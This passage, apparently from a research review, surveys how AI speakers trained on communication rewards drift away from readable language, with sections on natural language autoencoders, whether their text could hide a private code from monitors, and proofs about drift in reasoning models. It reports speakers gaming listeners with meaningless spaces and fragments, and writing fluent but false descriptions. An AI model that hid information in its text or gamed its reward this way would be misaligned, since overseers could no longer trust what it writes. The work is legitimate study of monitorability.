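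The number β is an exchange rate between reward and divergence. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives the best possible speaker for a given β:

S(u) = S₀(u) · exp(R(u) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. An utterance that earns one more unit of reward than another becomes exp(1/β) times as probable relative to it. With β = 1 the factor is 2.7, and with β = 0.1 it is about 22,000.

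In the reference game with the red circle, the rewards were −0.69 for "the red shape", −0.02 for "the red circle" and −0.01 for "floopy globber". Suppose the reference model assigns these phrases probabilities of 0.04, 0.02 and one in a billion. The table shows how the best speaker's preferences depend on β.

| β | "the red circle" compared with "the red shape" | "floopy globber" compared with "the red circle" |
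|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 times as likely | 5 × 10⁻⁸ times as likely |
| 1 | 0.98 times | 5 × 10⁻⁸ times |
| 0.1 | 406 times | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ times |
| 0.0005 | more than 10⁵⁰⁰ times | 24 times |

If β is too large, the speaker keeps sending the vague description about half the time, and if it is too small, the speaker switches to the code. Many values in between work here because the code earns only slightly more than good English. Choosing β would be harder in a task where a code earned far more than any readable message.

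The likelihood reward is a close relative of this penalty. The divergence splits into two parts, so the objective is equal to

average of [R(u) + β · log S₀(u)] + β · H(S)

where H(S) is the speaker's entropy, which is high when its utterances vary. A KL penalty is therefore a likelihood reward plus a bonus for variety, with the same weight on both. Lee and colleagues also used a bonus for variety, but gave it a separate weight α. The best speaker then follows the language model's probabilities raised to the power β_LM/α. If β_LM is twice α, a word that the language model considers ten times as likely as another becomes a hundred times as likely.

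Unequal weights of this kind may explain the extra quotation marks. On the photo captions, the speaker with the likelihood reward used 2,438 different tokens, compared with 2,867 before the game. The speaker trained on the communication reward alone used 3,197.

The penalty's effect depends on the reference model's input. If the input is only the preceding text, the penalty preserves fluency and common word choice, as a likelihood reward does. If the input also includes the image and the target, the reference model assigns a low probability to false descriptions, so the penalty also preserves meaning, to the extent that the original model described images correctly.

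Neither kind protects variety very well. Sullivan and Koller's measure of drift uses the opposite direction from the penalty, so it becomes very large if the model stops producing most of what people would write, while the penalty barely increases. A speaker that always sends "the red circle" has a penalty of only β · log(1/0.02), or 3.9β, however many other good descriptions it has stopped using.

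### A mask and a KL penalty in a multilingual model

In *Learning to translate by learning to communicate*, Downey, Liu and colleagues (2022) combined several of these methods in mBART, a translation model that Facebook pretrained on 25 languages. They wanted to improve translation between English and four other languages (Chinese, German, Nepali and Sinhala) without training on any translated sentences. mBART's tokenizer uses Unigram rather than BPE and has about 250,000 tokens, but this makes little difference to the methods because they act on token probabilities.

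In the image game, the half of mBART that writes text was the speaker, and the half that reads text was the listener, which had to pick the right photograph out of 16. Training had three parts.

1. In a warm start, the speaker learned to write English captions for photographs, and the listener learned to match captions to them.
2. The two halves then played the game for 2,048 steps with straight-through Gumbel-Softmax. The speaker wrote in English or in the other language, chosen at random.
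3. In backtranslation, the model translated ordinary sentences into the other language and learned to recover the originals from its own translations. In one version of the experiment, part of this stage came before the warm start.

During the game, the loss included a KL penalty for diverging from a reference model. This model was a copy of mBART's decoder that Downey and colleagues had trained further on web text in all the languages and then frozen. It did not receive the photograph as input, so the penalty could keep the speaker's text fluent but could not make it describe the photograph accurately.

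They also used a mask to keep the speaker in the right language. For each language, they counted how often each token occurs in mBART's training text and allowed only the most frequent tokens that together make up a chosen share of that text. In backtranslation without the game, this share was 90% for the first 2,048 steps and 99% after that. The stricter mask at the start counteracts mBART's tendency to copy its input instead of translating it.

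This mask keeps the speaker in the intended language and blocks rare tokens, including many that a listener may never have learned. It does not constrain grammar or meaning, because it ignores context. "Table table table" would pass because it contains only common English tokens. The mask also blocks some ordinary text. At 90%, it forbids one token in ten of ordinary text, so if forbidden tokens were spread evenly, only about 12% of 20-token sentences would contain none, compared with about 82% at 99%.

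In 2022, Downey and colleagues tried two versions of the game. In the image-to-image version, the speaker saw the photograph. In the text-to-image version, it read a human English caption of the photograph and had to restate it, often in the other language. The text-to-image version raised the BLEU score for Nepali to English from 4.74 to 6.20, while the score for the image-to-image version fell to 0.08.

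Downey, Zhou and colleagues (2023) repeated each experiment with three random seeds in a later version of the study, *Learning to translate by learning to communicate*. The table gives the scores for translation into English.

| Training | Nepali, 2022 | Nepali, 2023 (three seeds) | Sinhala, 2022 | Sinhala, 2023 (three seeds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backtranslation only | 4.74 | 4.74, 4.94, 5.07 | 4.53 | 4.53, 4.73, 4.35 |
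| With image-to-image game | 0.08 | 5.13, 5.30, 5.34 | 0.06 | 0.08, 0.02, 0.05 |
| With text-to-image game | 6.20 | 0.03, 0.11, 5.92 | 5.00 | 4.33, 0.19, 4.76 |

The 2023 version's main figures are each the best of three runs, and for Nepali they show a rise in BLEU from 5.07 to 5.92. But two of the three text-to-image runs for Nepali collapsed. Across all four languages, 4 of 12 text-to-image runs and 3 of 12 image-to-image runs ended close to zero, while none of the 12 runs without the game did. A developer with a validation set could discard the failed runs, but even the good ones translate Nepali badly, since a BLEU score of 6 is very low.

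The collapses happened with the KL penalty and the mask in place. Downey and colleagues suspect that the image-to-image version failed because the speaker learned to write from image data very different from the text representations it receives when translating. If so, the speaker lacked translation skill, and its messages may have stayed fluent. The researchers scored only the final translations. The study shows that communication can help a large pretrained model, but it gives no evidence on which safeguard mattered, because the follow-up experiments changed the image encoder and the order of the training stages but kept both the penalty and the mask.

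### Rewarding short messages in repeated games

People who repeatedly talk about the same things shorten their descriptions, so "the eighth floor patio of the computer science building" becomes "the patio". In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to do the same. The model's vocabulary is roughly five times the size of the one that Wang and colleagues' speaker turned into a code.

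In each game the speaker described four images, one at a time, over five rounds. For every description, the researchers sampled four candidates from the speaker and gave each to a Gemma listener. They ranked the shortest candidate that led to a correct pick above every candidate that was longer or failed. They trained the speaker on the resulting pairs with IPO, a method that makes the preferred text more probable relative to the other.

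IPO includes a KL penalty, with β = 0.3 in this study. In its standard form, IPO trains the model to widen the gap between the two texts' log-probabilities by 1/(2β) relative to the original model, and penalizes any further widening. With β = 0.3, the target is 1.67, which changes the ratio of their probabilities about fivefold. A change of this size can make a short description more common than a long one, but it cannot make a one-in-a-billion string a likely message.

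The way the researchers collected the pairs also helped keep the speaker close to natural language. All candidates came from the pretrained speaker, with a mask that excluded the least likely 5% of the probability at each step. The researchers simulated the games only once, before training, so the speaker could not repeatedly adjust to the listener's reactions. Such repeated adjustment led the speakers in Wang and colleagues' study to "Pagan Mix". The prompt contained one example game with human captions, a small substitute for a warm start.

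Vaduguru and colleagues then had people play as listeners. In games with photographs, the speaker's messages became 41% shorter over a game, and the listeners' success rose by about 15%. In games with tangrams, abstract shapes that have no standard names, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. By the fourth repetition of a photograph, people responded 52% faster.

Both parts of the preference rule were necessary. A speaker trained on success alone was more accurate, but its messages were much longer and grew by 7% during a game. With a speaker trained only to be brief, the listener, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, scored close to chance.

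The speaker's language did change somewhat, in ways that resembled what people do. The speaker dropped function words first and reused words that had worked before. In one game it stopped mentioning kites because two of the images contained them. But these short messages depend on the history of the game. The human listeners saw the correct image after every guess, so they could learn what the speaker meant by a phrase. Someone who joined in the last round might have understood less, and testing such listeners would show how much of the success came from plain English.

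### Learning from a listener's gaze

Most communication rewards arrive once, when the listener makes its choice. Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, rewarded each token separately, using a listener model's predictions of where a person would look after each word of the description. They trained the listener on 16,982 recordings of people's eye movements. The speaker was Molmo, an openly available model with seven billion parameters that reads images and text.

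One of Wright and Suhr's rewards measures how far each token moves the predicted gaze towards the target, as a share of the starting distance. If the gaze starts 200 pixels from the target, is 120 pixels away after "bottom" and reaches it after "left", the two words get rewards of 0.4 and 0.6. Another reward gives every token a 1 if the gaze lands on the target at any point. For comparison, they also trained speakers with the original Molmo, which points at a place in the image, as the listener.

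People then heard the descriptions through a speech synthesizer and clicked on the object they thought was meant.

| Speaker | Human success | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.2% | 15.4 |
| Gaze listener, distance reward | 75.5% | 4.0 |
| Gaze listener, any look at the target | 80.0% | 9.5 |
| Pointing listener, final answer only | 86.0% | 18.1 |
| Pointing listener, distance reward | 73.9% | 4.4 |
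| People's descriptions | 92.5% | 3.4 |

The gaze listener mainly shortened the speaker's messages, while people succeeded more often with the speaker trained on the ordinary reward for a correct final answer. Wright and Suhr also tried adding a plain length penalty to that ordinary reward. With another model as listener, the penalty cut descriptions from 19.7 words to 9.5 and lowered success only from 61.9% to 61.1%.

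Wright and Suhr used a KL penalty and a small bonus for variety as safeguards. The penalty measured divergence from the original Molmo, which saw the same image and target, so it discouraged drift in meaning as well as fluency. At β = 0.02, even a large divergence of 5 at one token subtracts only 0.1 from a reward that ranges from −1 to 1. The penalty was still necessary, because when they removed it from one of the gaze-trained speakers, the reward rose further late in training while the descriptions shrank to one or two tokens.

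The same β did not work for every model. Wright and Suhr repeated the experiments with two other speakers, using the same settings. Under several of the rewards, the descriptions from one of them, Google's PaliGemma, shrank from about three words to about one. Wright and Suhr attribute this to the lack of tuning for each model, especially of the KL penalty.

Some drift appeared even with the penalty, mostly in speakers trained with the pointing listener.

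- The speaker trained with the distance reward put double spaces in 53% of its descriptions, and sometimes put spaces between the tokens of a single word. The speech synthesizer then mispronounced the words, and listeners asked to read the text in 9% of trials, compared with 5% for the untrained speaker.
- A speaker that the researchers rewarded only for the tokens up to the listener's first correct point sent bare image coordinates in 0.8% of cases. The pointing listener can use coordinates because Molmo learned to read them, but a person cannot.
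- A gaze-trained speaker broke its descriptions into fragments, such as "Dark-haired man. Pink shirt." Over half of its descriptions had a full stop in the middle, compared with 19% before training.

Wright and Suhr think the extra spaces and full stops give the listener more chances to find the target without adding any meaning. This drift is possible because the listener responds to every token, including ones a person would not notice. For example, with the pointing listener, the distance reward raised success from 45.7% to 52.1% when another model played as listener, but lowered it slightly with people. A KL penalty does little against this drift, since a space or a full stop is never very improbable.

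### Human captions before the reward

Wright and Suhr also tested how much a warm start on human descriptions helps. They trained Molmo on people's descriptions of objects in photographs, using about 88 examples in the smallest case, and scored it with a model as the listener.

| Speaker | Success with model listener | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.7% | 16.4 |
| Best reward-trained speaker | 61.9% | 19.7 |
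| 88 human descriptions, no reward | 60.3% | 3.3 |
| 88 human descriptions, then gaze distance reward | 55.2% | 3.8 |
| 88 human descriptions, then reward for any look at the target | 59.5% | 7.3 |
| All 8,800 human descriptions, no reward | 64.4% | 3.3 |

Training on a few dozen human examples did almost as well as the best reward and produced descriptions of human length. Adding a gaze reward afterwards made the speaker worse on both measures. The comparison somewhat favours the human examples, because two of the four test sets come from the same collection as the training descriptions. Wright and Suhr also chose the reward settings for an untrained Molmo, and a stronger KL penalty might have preserved more of what the speaker had learned from people.

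A warm start gives the speaker human wording, and a KL penalty that uses the warm-started model as its reference can keep the speaker close to that wording. Developers have combined the two methods at a larger scale to train two language models that communicate in free text. In Wright and Suhr's experiment, the reward would have had to improve on a speaker that already described objects about as briefly as people do. Rewards help more on tasks for which nobody has written examples.

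## Two language models that communicate through free text

In May 2026, Anthropic applied communication-based training to copies of large language models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained a speaker to describe a model's internal state in up to about 500 tokens, and a listener to rebuild that state from the text alone. The speaker's text stayed readable even though it could choose any token in its vocabulary, but many of the specific claims in it were false.

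### From a vector to text and back

When a language model reads text, each of its layers computes a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation, for every token. Activations can hold information that the model never writes out, so Anthropic reads them when it checks a model for unsafe behaviour before release.

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a restricted code. In a natural language autoencoder, the code is text. The method uses three copies of the same model.

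1. The target model reads some text, and the program records the activation of one token at one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model.
2. The speaker receives a fixed prompt with a placeholder token. The program replaces the placeholder's embedding with the activation, and the speaker writes a description.
3. The listener reads the description and nothing else. It has only the layers up to the chosen one, and a learned linear formula turns its last activation into a guess at the original.

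The listener is smaller because it lacks the later layers. In the openly available pair for Llama-3.3-70B, listed in kitft's *NLA Models*, the speaker has 71 billion parameters and the listener has 47 billion.

Let h be the activation, scaled to length 1, let z be the text, and let ĥ(z) be the listener's guess. Then

loss = average over h, and over the texts z that the speaker writes for h, of ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

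where ‖h − ĥ(z)‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A listener that always guesses the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. For example, if the only two activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5), and its squared distance from each is 0.5. If the listener guesses (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), the loss is 0.08 and the FVE is 1 − 0.08/0.5, or 0.84.

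### How the two models learn

The speaker and the listener both learn from the same texts at every step. The listener learns by regression to predict the original activations from the speaker's texts, with squared error as the loss.

The speaker learns from the reward −‖h − ĥ(z)‖². The listener acts as a fixed scorer during this update, and no gradient passes back through it. For the openly available models, the researchers used GRPO, a relative of REINFORCE that samples several texts for the same activation and uses their average reward as the baseline.

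### What keeps the text readable

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that nothing in the loss requires the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. Spare capacity was useless in the three-image game, but here it would give a code an advantage over ordinary English. A text of 500 tokens from a vocabulary as large as Gemma 3's (about 262,000) can carry up to 9,000 bits. Ordinary English of that length carries roughly 2,200 bits, at the 0.92 bits per byte that Maliyawala and Lisal's BPE model needed. A code could therefore send about four times as much information about the activation.

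In the first attempts, both models started as plain copies of the target model. Training was unstable because the speaker had never received an activation in place of a word and wrote nonsense. In some of these runs, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising, a clear case of language drift.

They therefore added a warm start. They cut text snippets at random points, recorded the activation of the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point, which in practice produced summaries of the text. The speaker then learned to write the summary from the activation, and the listener learned to predict the activation from the summary. The summaries had short paragraphs with topic headings, and the speaker kept this style throughout later training.

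The second safeguard is a KL penalty, which compares the speaker's probabilities for the next token with those it had after the warm start (Šekrst and Geld, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*). In a later version for Qwen3-8B, Bazzani and Mossing (2026, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*) used a penalty weight of 0.01, limited texts to 150 tokens, and sampled from the speaker's probabilities with no cutoff for unlikely tokens. The warm start and the penalty thus replace the mask or small vocabulary used with other speakers.

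The form of the reward also affects the writing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues apply a logarithm to it to limit the effect of a few very large errors in Gemma-3-27B. In informal experiments, models trained without the logarithm learned more slowly but produced substantially better writing at the same FVE.

### Scores and cost

The warm start alone typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and training with the reward raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps raised the FVE by about the same amount. For Gemma-3-27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 576 chip-hours.

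Using a trained pair also takes a lot of compute. The speaker writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover longer transcripts in full.

### Whether the text carries hidden information

A readable text can still hide a code, for example in its capital letters or the order of its paragraphs. To look for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the speaker's texts before the listener read them and measured how much the FVE fell.

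| Change to the text | What the listener loses | Fall in FVE |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Exact wording | Small |
| Shuffled bullet points | Order | Small |
| Translation into French | Nearly all the original tokens | Small |
| Removal of contradictory claims | Some of the content | Substantial |
| Summary in two or three sentences | Most of the detail | Substantial |

The first three changes keep the meaning, and the drop in score they caused did not grow during training. At least one of them would break a code built on capitals, unusual token splits or word order. The last two changes remove information, so a lower score is expected even without a code and is weak evidence of one.

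These tests would miss a code that works through meaning. Lee and colleagues' speaker used "punk" for "child", and a French translation would preserve that substitution. Editing the text gives better evidence. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the speaker's text for the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" (and "carrots" to "cheese"), passed both versions through the listener, and added the difference between its two guesses to the activation inside Opus 4.6. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The edit probably would not have worked if "rabbit" had stood for something else.

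In a similar experiment, researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" and Opus 4.6 changed its answers. Šekrst and Geld object that the edit might act on the model much as an instruction would, so the result does not prove that the original text described a belief. But it still suggests that the listener takes these words in their ordinary sense.

### Readable text that is false

Writing quality fell steadily as training went on. The speakers also made false claims about the text that the target model had read, at a substantial and roughly constant rate. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the speaker named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims about the theme were correct more often than claims about names or details, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language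 Autoencoders* (2026), recommends reading the descriptions for themes and confirming findings by other methods.

The loss can stay low despite such errors because a text can identify an activation without describing it correctly. If the speaker always writes "Joseon chronicle" for Korean court history, the listener can learn what that phrase indicates, whether or not the passage mentions a chronicle. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, deleting true claims hurt the listener's guess more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. According to *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), users of these pairs nevertheless rely mainly on the reconstruction score.

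Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no such score can guarantee that a text means what it appears to mean. Let σ be any reversible rewriting of texts, such as swapping "rabbit" and "mouse" everywhere. Give the speaker a final step that applies σ, and give the listener a first step that undoes it. The new listener's guess is

ĥ(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = ĥ(z)

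so every score that depends only on the activation and the guess stays the same. A person, however, now reads about a mouse where the old text had a rabbit. The proof shows that misleading pairs with perfect scores are possible, but not that training tends to produce them.

### How far the warm start shapes the text

Zhang and Turner tested whether training with the reward would correct a bad warm start. They had Claude write false statements about each snippet instead of summaries, then trained a pair of Qwen2.5-7B models on them in the usual way. Denamganaï compares this pair with an ordinary one. The FVE was 0.68 for the pair with the false start and 0.70 for the ordinary pair, but a judge found only 0.7% of claims plausible from the speaker trained on false statements, against 7.6% from the ordinary speaker. The ordinary speaker's share of plausible claims had also fallen during training,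 from 21% after the warm start.

Training does remove text that is useless to the listener. In another experiment, Claude ended every summary with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, and the speaker dropped the sentence within 100 rounds of training. A sentence that never changes uses tokens and gives the listener no information about the activation. A false sentence that varies with the activation is useful, so the reward does not push the speaker to correct it. The false-start pair's high score probably came partly from the snippet's last word, which Claude usually quoted correctly even when it invented everything else.

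These experiments used a small model and 20,000 documents, so the share of false claims may differ in larger pairs. That share did not grow with training in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' Claude models.

Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method, described in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. He trained two small add-ons to Qwen3-8B, one as the speaker and one as the listener, on activations from the middle layer. The warm start used about 50,000 examples of answering questions about activations and predicting nearby tokens. He then ran 4,000 steps of GRPO with four texts per activation, each limited to 128 tokens. The reference for the KL penalty was the original Qwen3-8B, which received only the generated text, so the penalty could preserve fluency but not accuracy.

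Chalnev's speaker also wrote plausible English, but it mostly guessed at the surrounding text instead of describing what the model was computing. For a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, it wrote about Sarah and marbles. The cosine between the original activation and the listener's reconstruction was about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. Among 1,000 activations, the correct one was closest to the listener's guess in 95.7% of cases.

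The texts lost much of the information in the activations. When the answer to an arithmetic problem had two digits, the speaker never gave it exactly, while a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the activation) identified the first digit every time. A judge reading the descriptions identified the language of a text no better than chance until Chalnev added multilingual text to the training data, which raised the judge's accuracy to between 78.5% and 85.5%. A language model does not learn to mention the language of a text unless doing so helps it in training.

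### What outside readers recover

The held-out listener test has a direct equivalent here, since other models can read the speaker's text. In one of Anthropic's tests, an auditing model without access to the training data had to find a hidden motivation that researchers had given a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the speaker's texts and less than 3% of the time without them.

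Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B could often judge when a book excerpt was written, or identify an essay writer's native language, more accurately from the speaker's descriptions of the passage than from the passage itself. The descriptions evidently contained information that the model could detect in the passage but not easily report.

Denamganaï set a harder test, in which the reader had to tell a true account of a conversation from up to eight accounts with one or two altered details. The score is the share of altered accounts that the reader ranked below the true one. Because a reader can sometimes spot altered accounts without information about the conversation, each reader also took the test with a text from the wrong conversation. The gain is the improvement over that baseline with the right text, as a fraction of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. For example,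 a rise from 0.563 to 0.615 is a gain of 0.052/0.437, or 12%. An easier test used true accounts of other conversations as the alternatives. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Reader | Score, other conversations | Gain, altered details | Gain, altered details, true account reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reading the conversation | 0.97 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Language model reading the speaker's text | 0.86 | 12.0% | 12.5% |
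| The speaker's own listener, reading its text | 0.79 | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B's listener, reading the same text | 0.81 | 18.1% | 7.3% |

The two listeners turned the speaker's text and each account into activations and compared them. All the readers of the speaker's text could usually tell which conversation it came from, but they recovered little of the detail. The two listeners' gains on reworded accounts were too small to distinguish from zero.

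With Qwen's speaker, Qwen's own listener gained no more than Gemma's, as it should have if the pair had developed a private code. With Gemma's speaker, Gemma's own listener gained 12.2 percentage points more than Qwen's, which suggests some shared convention. When the accounts were reworded, however, Qwen's listener gained 18 points more than Gemma's, and Denamganaï does not explain this reversal. Private codes therefore cannot explain why both pairs did poorly on details.

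Longer training did not reliably help outside readers. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, every measure improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, the reconstruction reward kept rising, but the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period or how the model had solved a mathematics problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details useful to the listener displaced details useful to a person.

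The speaker can help the listener by copying the original text, without explaining anything. When Bazzani and Mossing gave the speaker the activations of 12 neighbouring tokens instead of one, its texts copied runs of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the original on average, up from 2.8. A listener given only the last 12 tokens of the original text reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the speaker and listener together. Copied text is perfect English and would pass every readability test, but a reader who already has the conversation learns nothing from it.

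Bazzani and Mossing also tried rewarding the speaker for accuracy, using Claude Opus 4.8 to score its claims. Doing this throughout training made false claims rarer, but mainly by making the texts vaguer. For example, the speaker wrote "Academic event or presentation announcement" instead of the specific but wrong "UC Berkeley student organization presentation". Adding the reward for only the last 50 rounds improved accuracy with a much smaller loss of detail.

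### Why the result differs from 2021

Wang and colleagues' large-vocabulary speaker ended up producing strings like "Pagan Mix", while these speakers, some of which have vocabularies several times larger, still write English. The two set-ups also differ in almost every other way.

| | 2021 speaker | Natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker before the reward | Untrained | Pretrained, with a warm start on summaries |
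| Listener before the reward | Trained on captions only | Pretrained, with a warm start on summaries |
| Listener during the reward | Frozen | Keeps learning |
| Learning signal | Gradient through the listener | Reward for sampled texts |
| KL penalty | None | Yes |
| Task | Pick one of three images | Rebuild thousands of numbers |

The warm start has the strongest evidence. The early Anthropic runs used pretrained models on both sides, but without a warm start their text still sometimes became garbled, so pretraining alone was not enough. Zhang and Turner's results also show that a speaker largely keeps the kind of text it starts with, even when that text is false. It is unclear how much the KL penalty adds, because all the successful runs described above used both safeguards.

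The learning signal probably matters too. A reward for sampled texts reinforces only what the speaker already writes, which is English after a warm start. The straight-through Gumbel-Softmax gradient used in 2021 could also raise the probability of tokens the speaker had never sent. Chalnev tried replacing his reward with this method but had not got it to work.

The task itself makes success by chance much less likely than in the three-image game, where a meaningless token that shifts the listener's scores at random favours the target one time in three. Gemma-3-12B's activations have 3,840 numbers, so the cosine between a random direction and a given target has a standard deviation of 1/√3840, or about 0.016. By the bound derived earlier for the highest of V random scores, the best of 262,000 random directions would have an average cosine of at most 5.0 × 0.016, or 0.08. Real activations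 are not spread evenly in all directions, so a lucky token could do somewhat better, but it would still fall far short of the 0.8 that Chalnev's pair reached.

This argument covers only accidents in a listener's untrained responses. A listener that keeps learning can also adopt a new meaning for a word, as Lee and colleagues' listener did with "punk", so freezing it should have been the safer choice. Yet the autoencoders' texts stayed readable without a frozen listener. The amount of training was similar. Bazzani and Mossing's speakers each wrote about a million texts (500 rounds of 256 activations, with eight texts per activation), and the 2021 speaker wrote 1.5 million messages.

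## Whether reward can be maximised without losing readable text

Unlike natural language autoencoders, most reasoning models train without a separate listener to score their text. The model writes out its reasoning and then an answer, and a program rewards it if the answer is correct. In October 2026, Sullivan and Koller proved that reasoning trained this way can drift from human language without limit, and that any cap on the drift lowers the achievable reward. But their measure of drift can also rise while a model writes readable text, so the proofs do not show whether a model can earn the full reward in plain English.

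### The model as its own listener

Let x be a problem, a* its correct answer, z a reasoning text and π the model. The average reward is

R(π) = average over x of the sum, over all reasoning texts z, of π(z|x) · π(a*|x, z)

Here π(z|x) is the model's probability of writing z, and π(a*|x, z) is its probability of answering correctly after reading z. The model acts first as the speaker and then as the listener. Unlike the listener in a reference game, it is also given the problem x. Any update that changes how it writes can also change how it reads.

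Sullivan and Koller treat the reasoning and the answer as one text when they measure drift. As before, LD(π) is the average KL divergence from P, the unknown distribution of what people would write, to the model π.

### Three theorems

The proofs assume a finite vocabulary and texts of limited length. They also assume that people, the training data and any actual model give every possible text a probability above zero.

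**Theorem 1.** If the only requirement is that the reward never falls during training, drift has no upper limit. For every starting model π₀, the supremum of LD(πₙ) over all such training runs π₀, …, πₙ is infinite.

To prove this, Sullivan and Koller imagine a model π* that always writes the reasoning people are least likely to write, followed by the correct answer. They mix it with the starting model:

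πₙ = [1/(n + 1)] · π₀ + [n/(n + 1)] · π*

The mixture's reward is the same weighted average of the two rewards, so it never falls below the reward of π₀. As n grows, every text other than the one π* writes becomes less and less likely. People still write those texts, so log(P/π) grows without limit.

**Theorem 2.** Suppose a model instead trains on worked solutions from a distribution D, and its cross-entropy loss on D never rises. Then there is a finite γ such that LD(πₙ) ≤ γ for every run from the same starting model.

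The loss rises as the model gives a lower probability to any text that D contains. If D gives a text probability d and the loss on that problem is at most C, then −d · log π ≤ C, where π is the probability the model gives that text. So π is at least exp(−C/d), which is above zero.

However, the limit can be enormous, because one of its factors is the largest ratio between the probability that people give a text and the probability that D gives it. If D made each token of a 256-token text 0.9 times as likely as people do, the ratio for that text would be about 500 billion. A model that memorises a small dataset can also break the assumption, because its loss may rise on new examples from D. Sullivan and Koller accept that a particular supervised run could drift further than a particular run with a reward.

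**Theorem 3.** For every cap ε on drift there is a looser cap δ that allows a higher reward:

max R(π) with LD(π) ≤ δ > max R(π) with LD(π) ≤ ε

The model with the highest possible reward always gives the correct answer, so it gives every wrong answer a probability of zero. Since people sometimes write wrong answers, its drift is infinite. Mixing a little of this model into the best model that obeys the cap ε raises the reward. The mixture must therefore exceed the cap, since otherwise it would be better than the best model under the cap.

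### Readable text with large drift

The proof of Theorem 1 holds even if π* always writes the most natural solution, because every other solution still loses its probability and drift still grows without limit.

Suppose people solve a problem in ten equally common ways. One model almost always writes the first and gives each of the others a probability of one in a million. 1% of the time, a second model writes exactly as people do, and otherwise it writes a string of gibberish that has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ in human language. The table compares Sullivan and Koller's measure with the divergence in the opposite direction, from the model to human language.

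| Model | Drift, people to model | Divergence, model to people |
|---|---|---|
| One good solution almost every time | 10.1 | 2.3 |
| Gibberish 99% of the time | 4.6 | 114 |

Sullivan and Koller's measure is larger for the fluent model, because that model has almost stopped writing the other nine solutions. KL penalties use the divergence in the opposite direction, which measures how unusual the model's own texts are and is closer to what a reader cares about. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) links the first direction to supervised training and the second to reinforcement learning.

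### The price of a cap

Theorem 3 does not give the amount of reward that a cap costs. For a single problem with one correct answer, the amount is easy to calculate. Let h be the share of human attempts that end in the correct answer, and q the model's success rate. The smallest drift at which a model can reach q is

h · log(h/q) + (1 − h) · log[(1 − h)/(1 − q)]

A model reaches this minimum by writing the same texts as people in the same proportions, except that correct attempts are more common and wrong ones rarer.

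| Share of human attempts that are correct | Drift needed for 90% success | For 99% | For 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 1.18 | 2.09 |
| 0.1% | 2.29 | 4.59 | 6.89 |

On the easier problem, a cap of 2.1 adds only about one failure in a thousand. On the harder one, reaching 99% success requires a drift of about 4.6, the same as for the model that writes gibberish 99% of the time. Yet the successful model still writes only the kinds of things people write, and has just become as reliable as the best solvers.

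Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in Theorem 3 can come entirely from the answers. They reply that on a problem most people get wrong, a model that kept human reasoning and still answered correctly would have to give right answers after wrong reasoning, so the reasoning would no longer mean what it did. But the model can also favour the rare correct reasoning, which they assume people write with nonzero probability.

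Requiring readable text therefore lowers the best possible reward only if some unreadable text leads the model to the right answer more reliably than any readable reasoning does. The theorems do not cover this condition, which depends on the model and the task.

### Does training drift in practice?

The theorems also do not predict which model will result from training. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They compared supervised training with GRPO, which used a reward for success and no KL penalty. For the same gain on the new task, GRPO moved the model less than supervised training did, as measured by the KL divergence from the original model to the trained one. They argue that training a model on its own samples mostly makes the text it already writes more common.

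This tendency should favour readability, but we can't infer from it what happens on tasks that the base model cannot do. Sullivan and Koller suggest that drift is a side effect of learning new behaviour. If the base model can already reason its way to the answer, the reward only makes that reasoning more frequent, but if it cannot, the model has to find a new way to reach the answer, and its wording may change in the process.

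They tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with three base models: Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trained each model five times with supervised learning on worked solutions and five times with a reward for the final answer, using different random seeds. To measure how readable the reasoning was, they cut each reasoning text at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length. Three small instruction-tuned models then guessed the trained model's answer without seeing the problem. A guess counted if it matched that answer, even if the answer was wrong.

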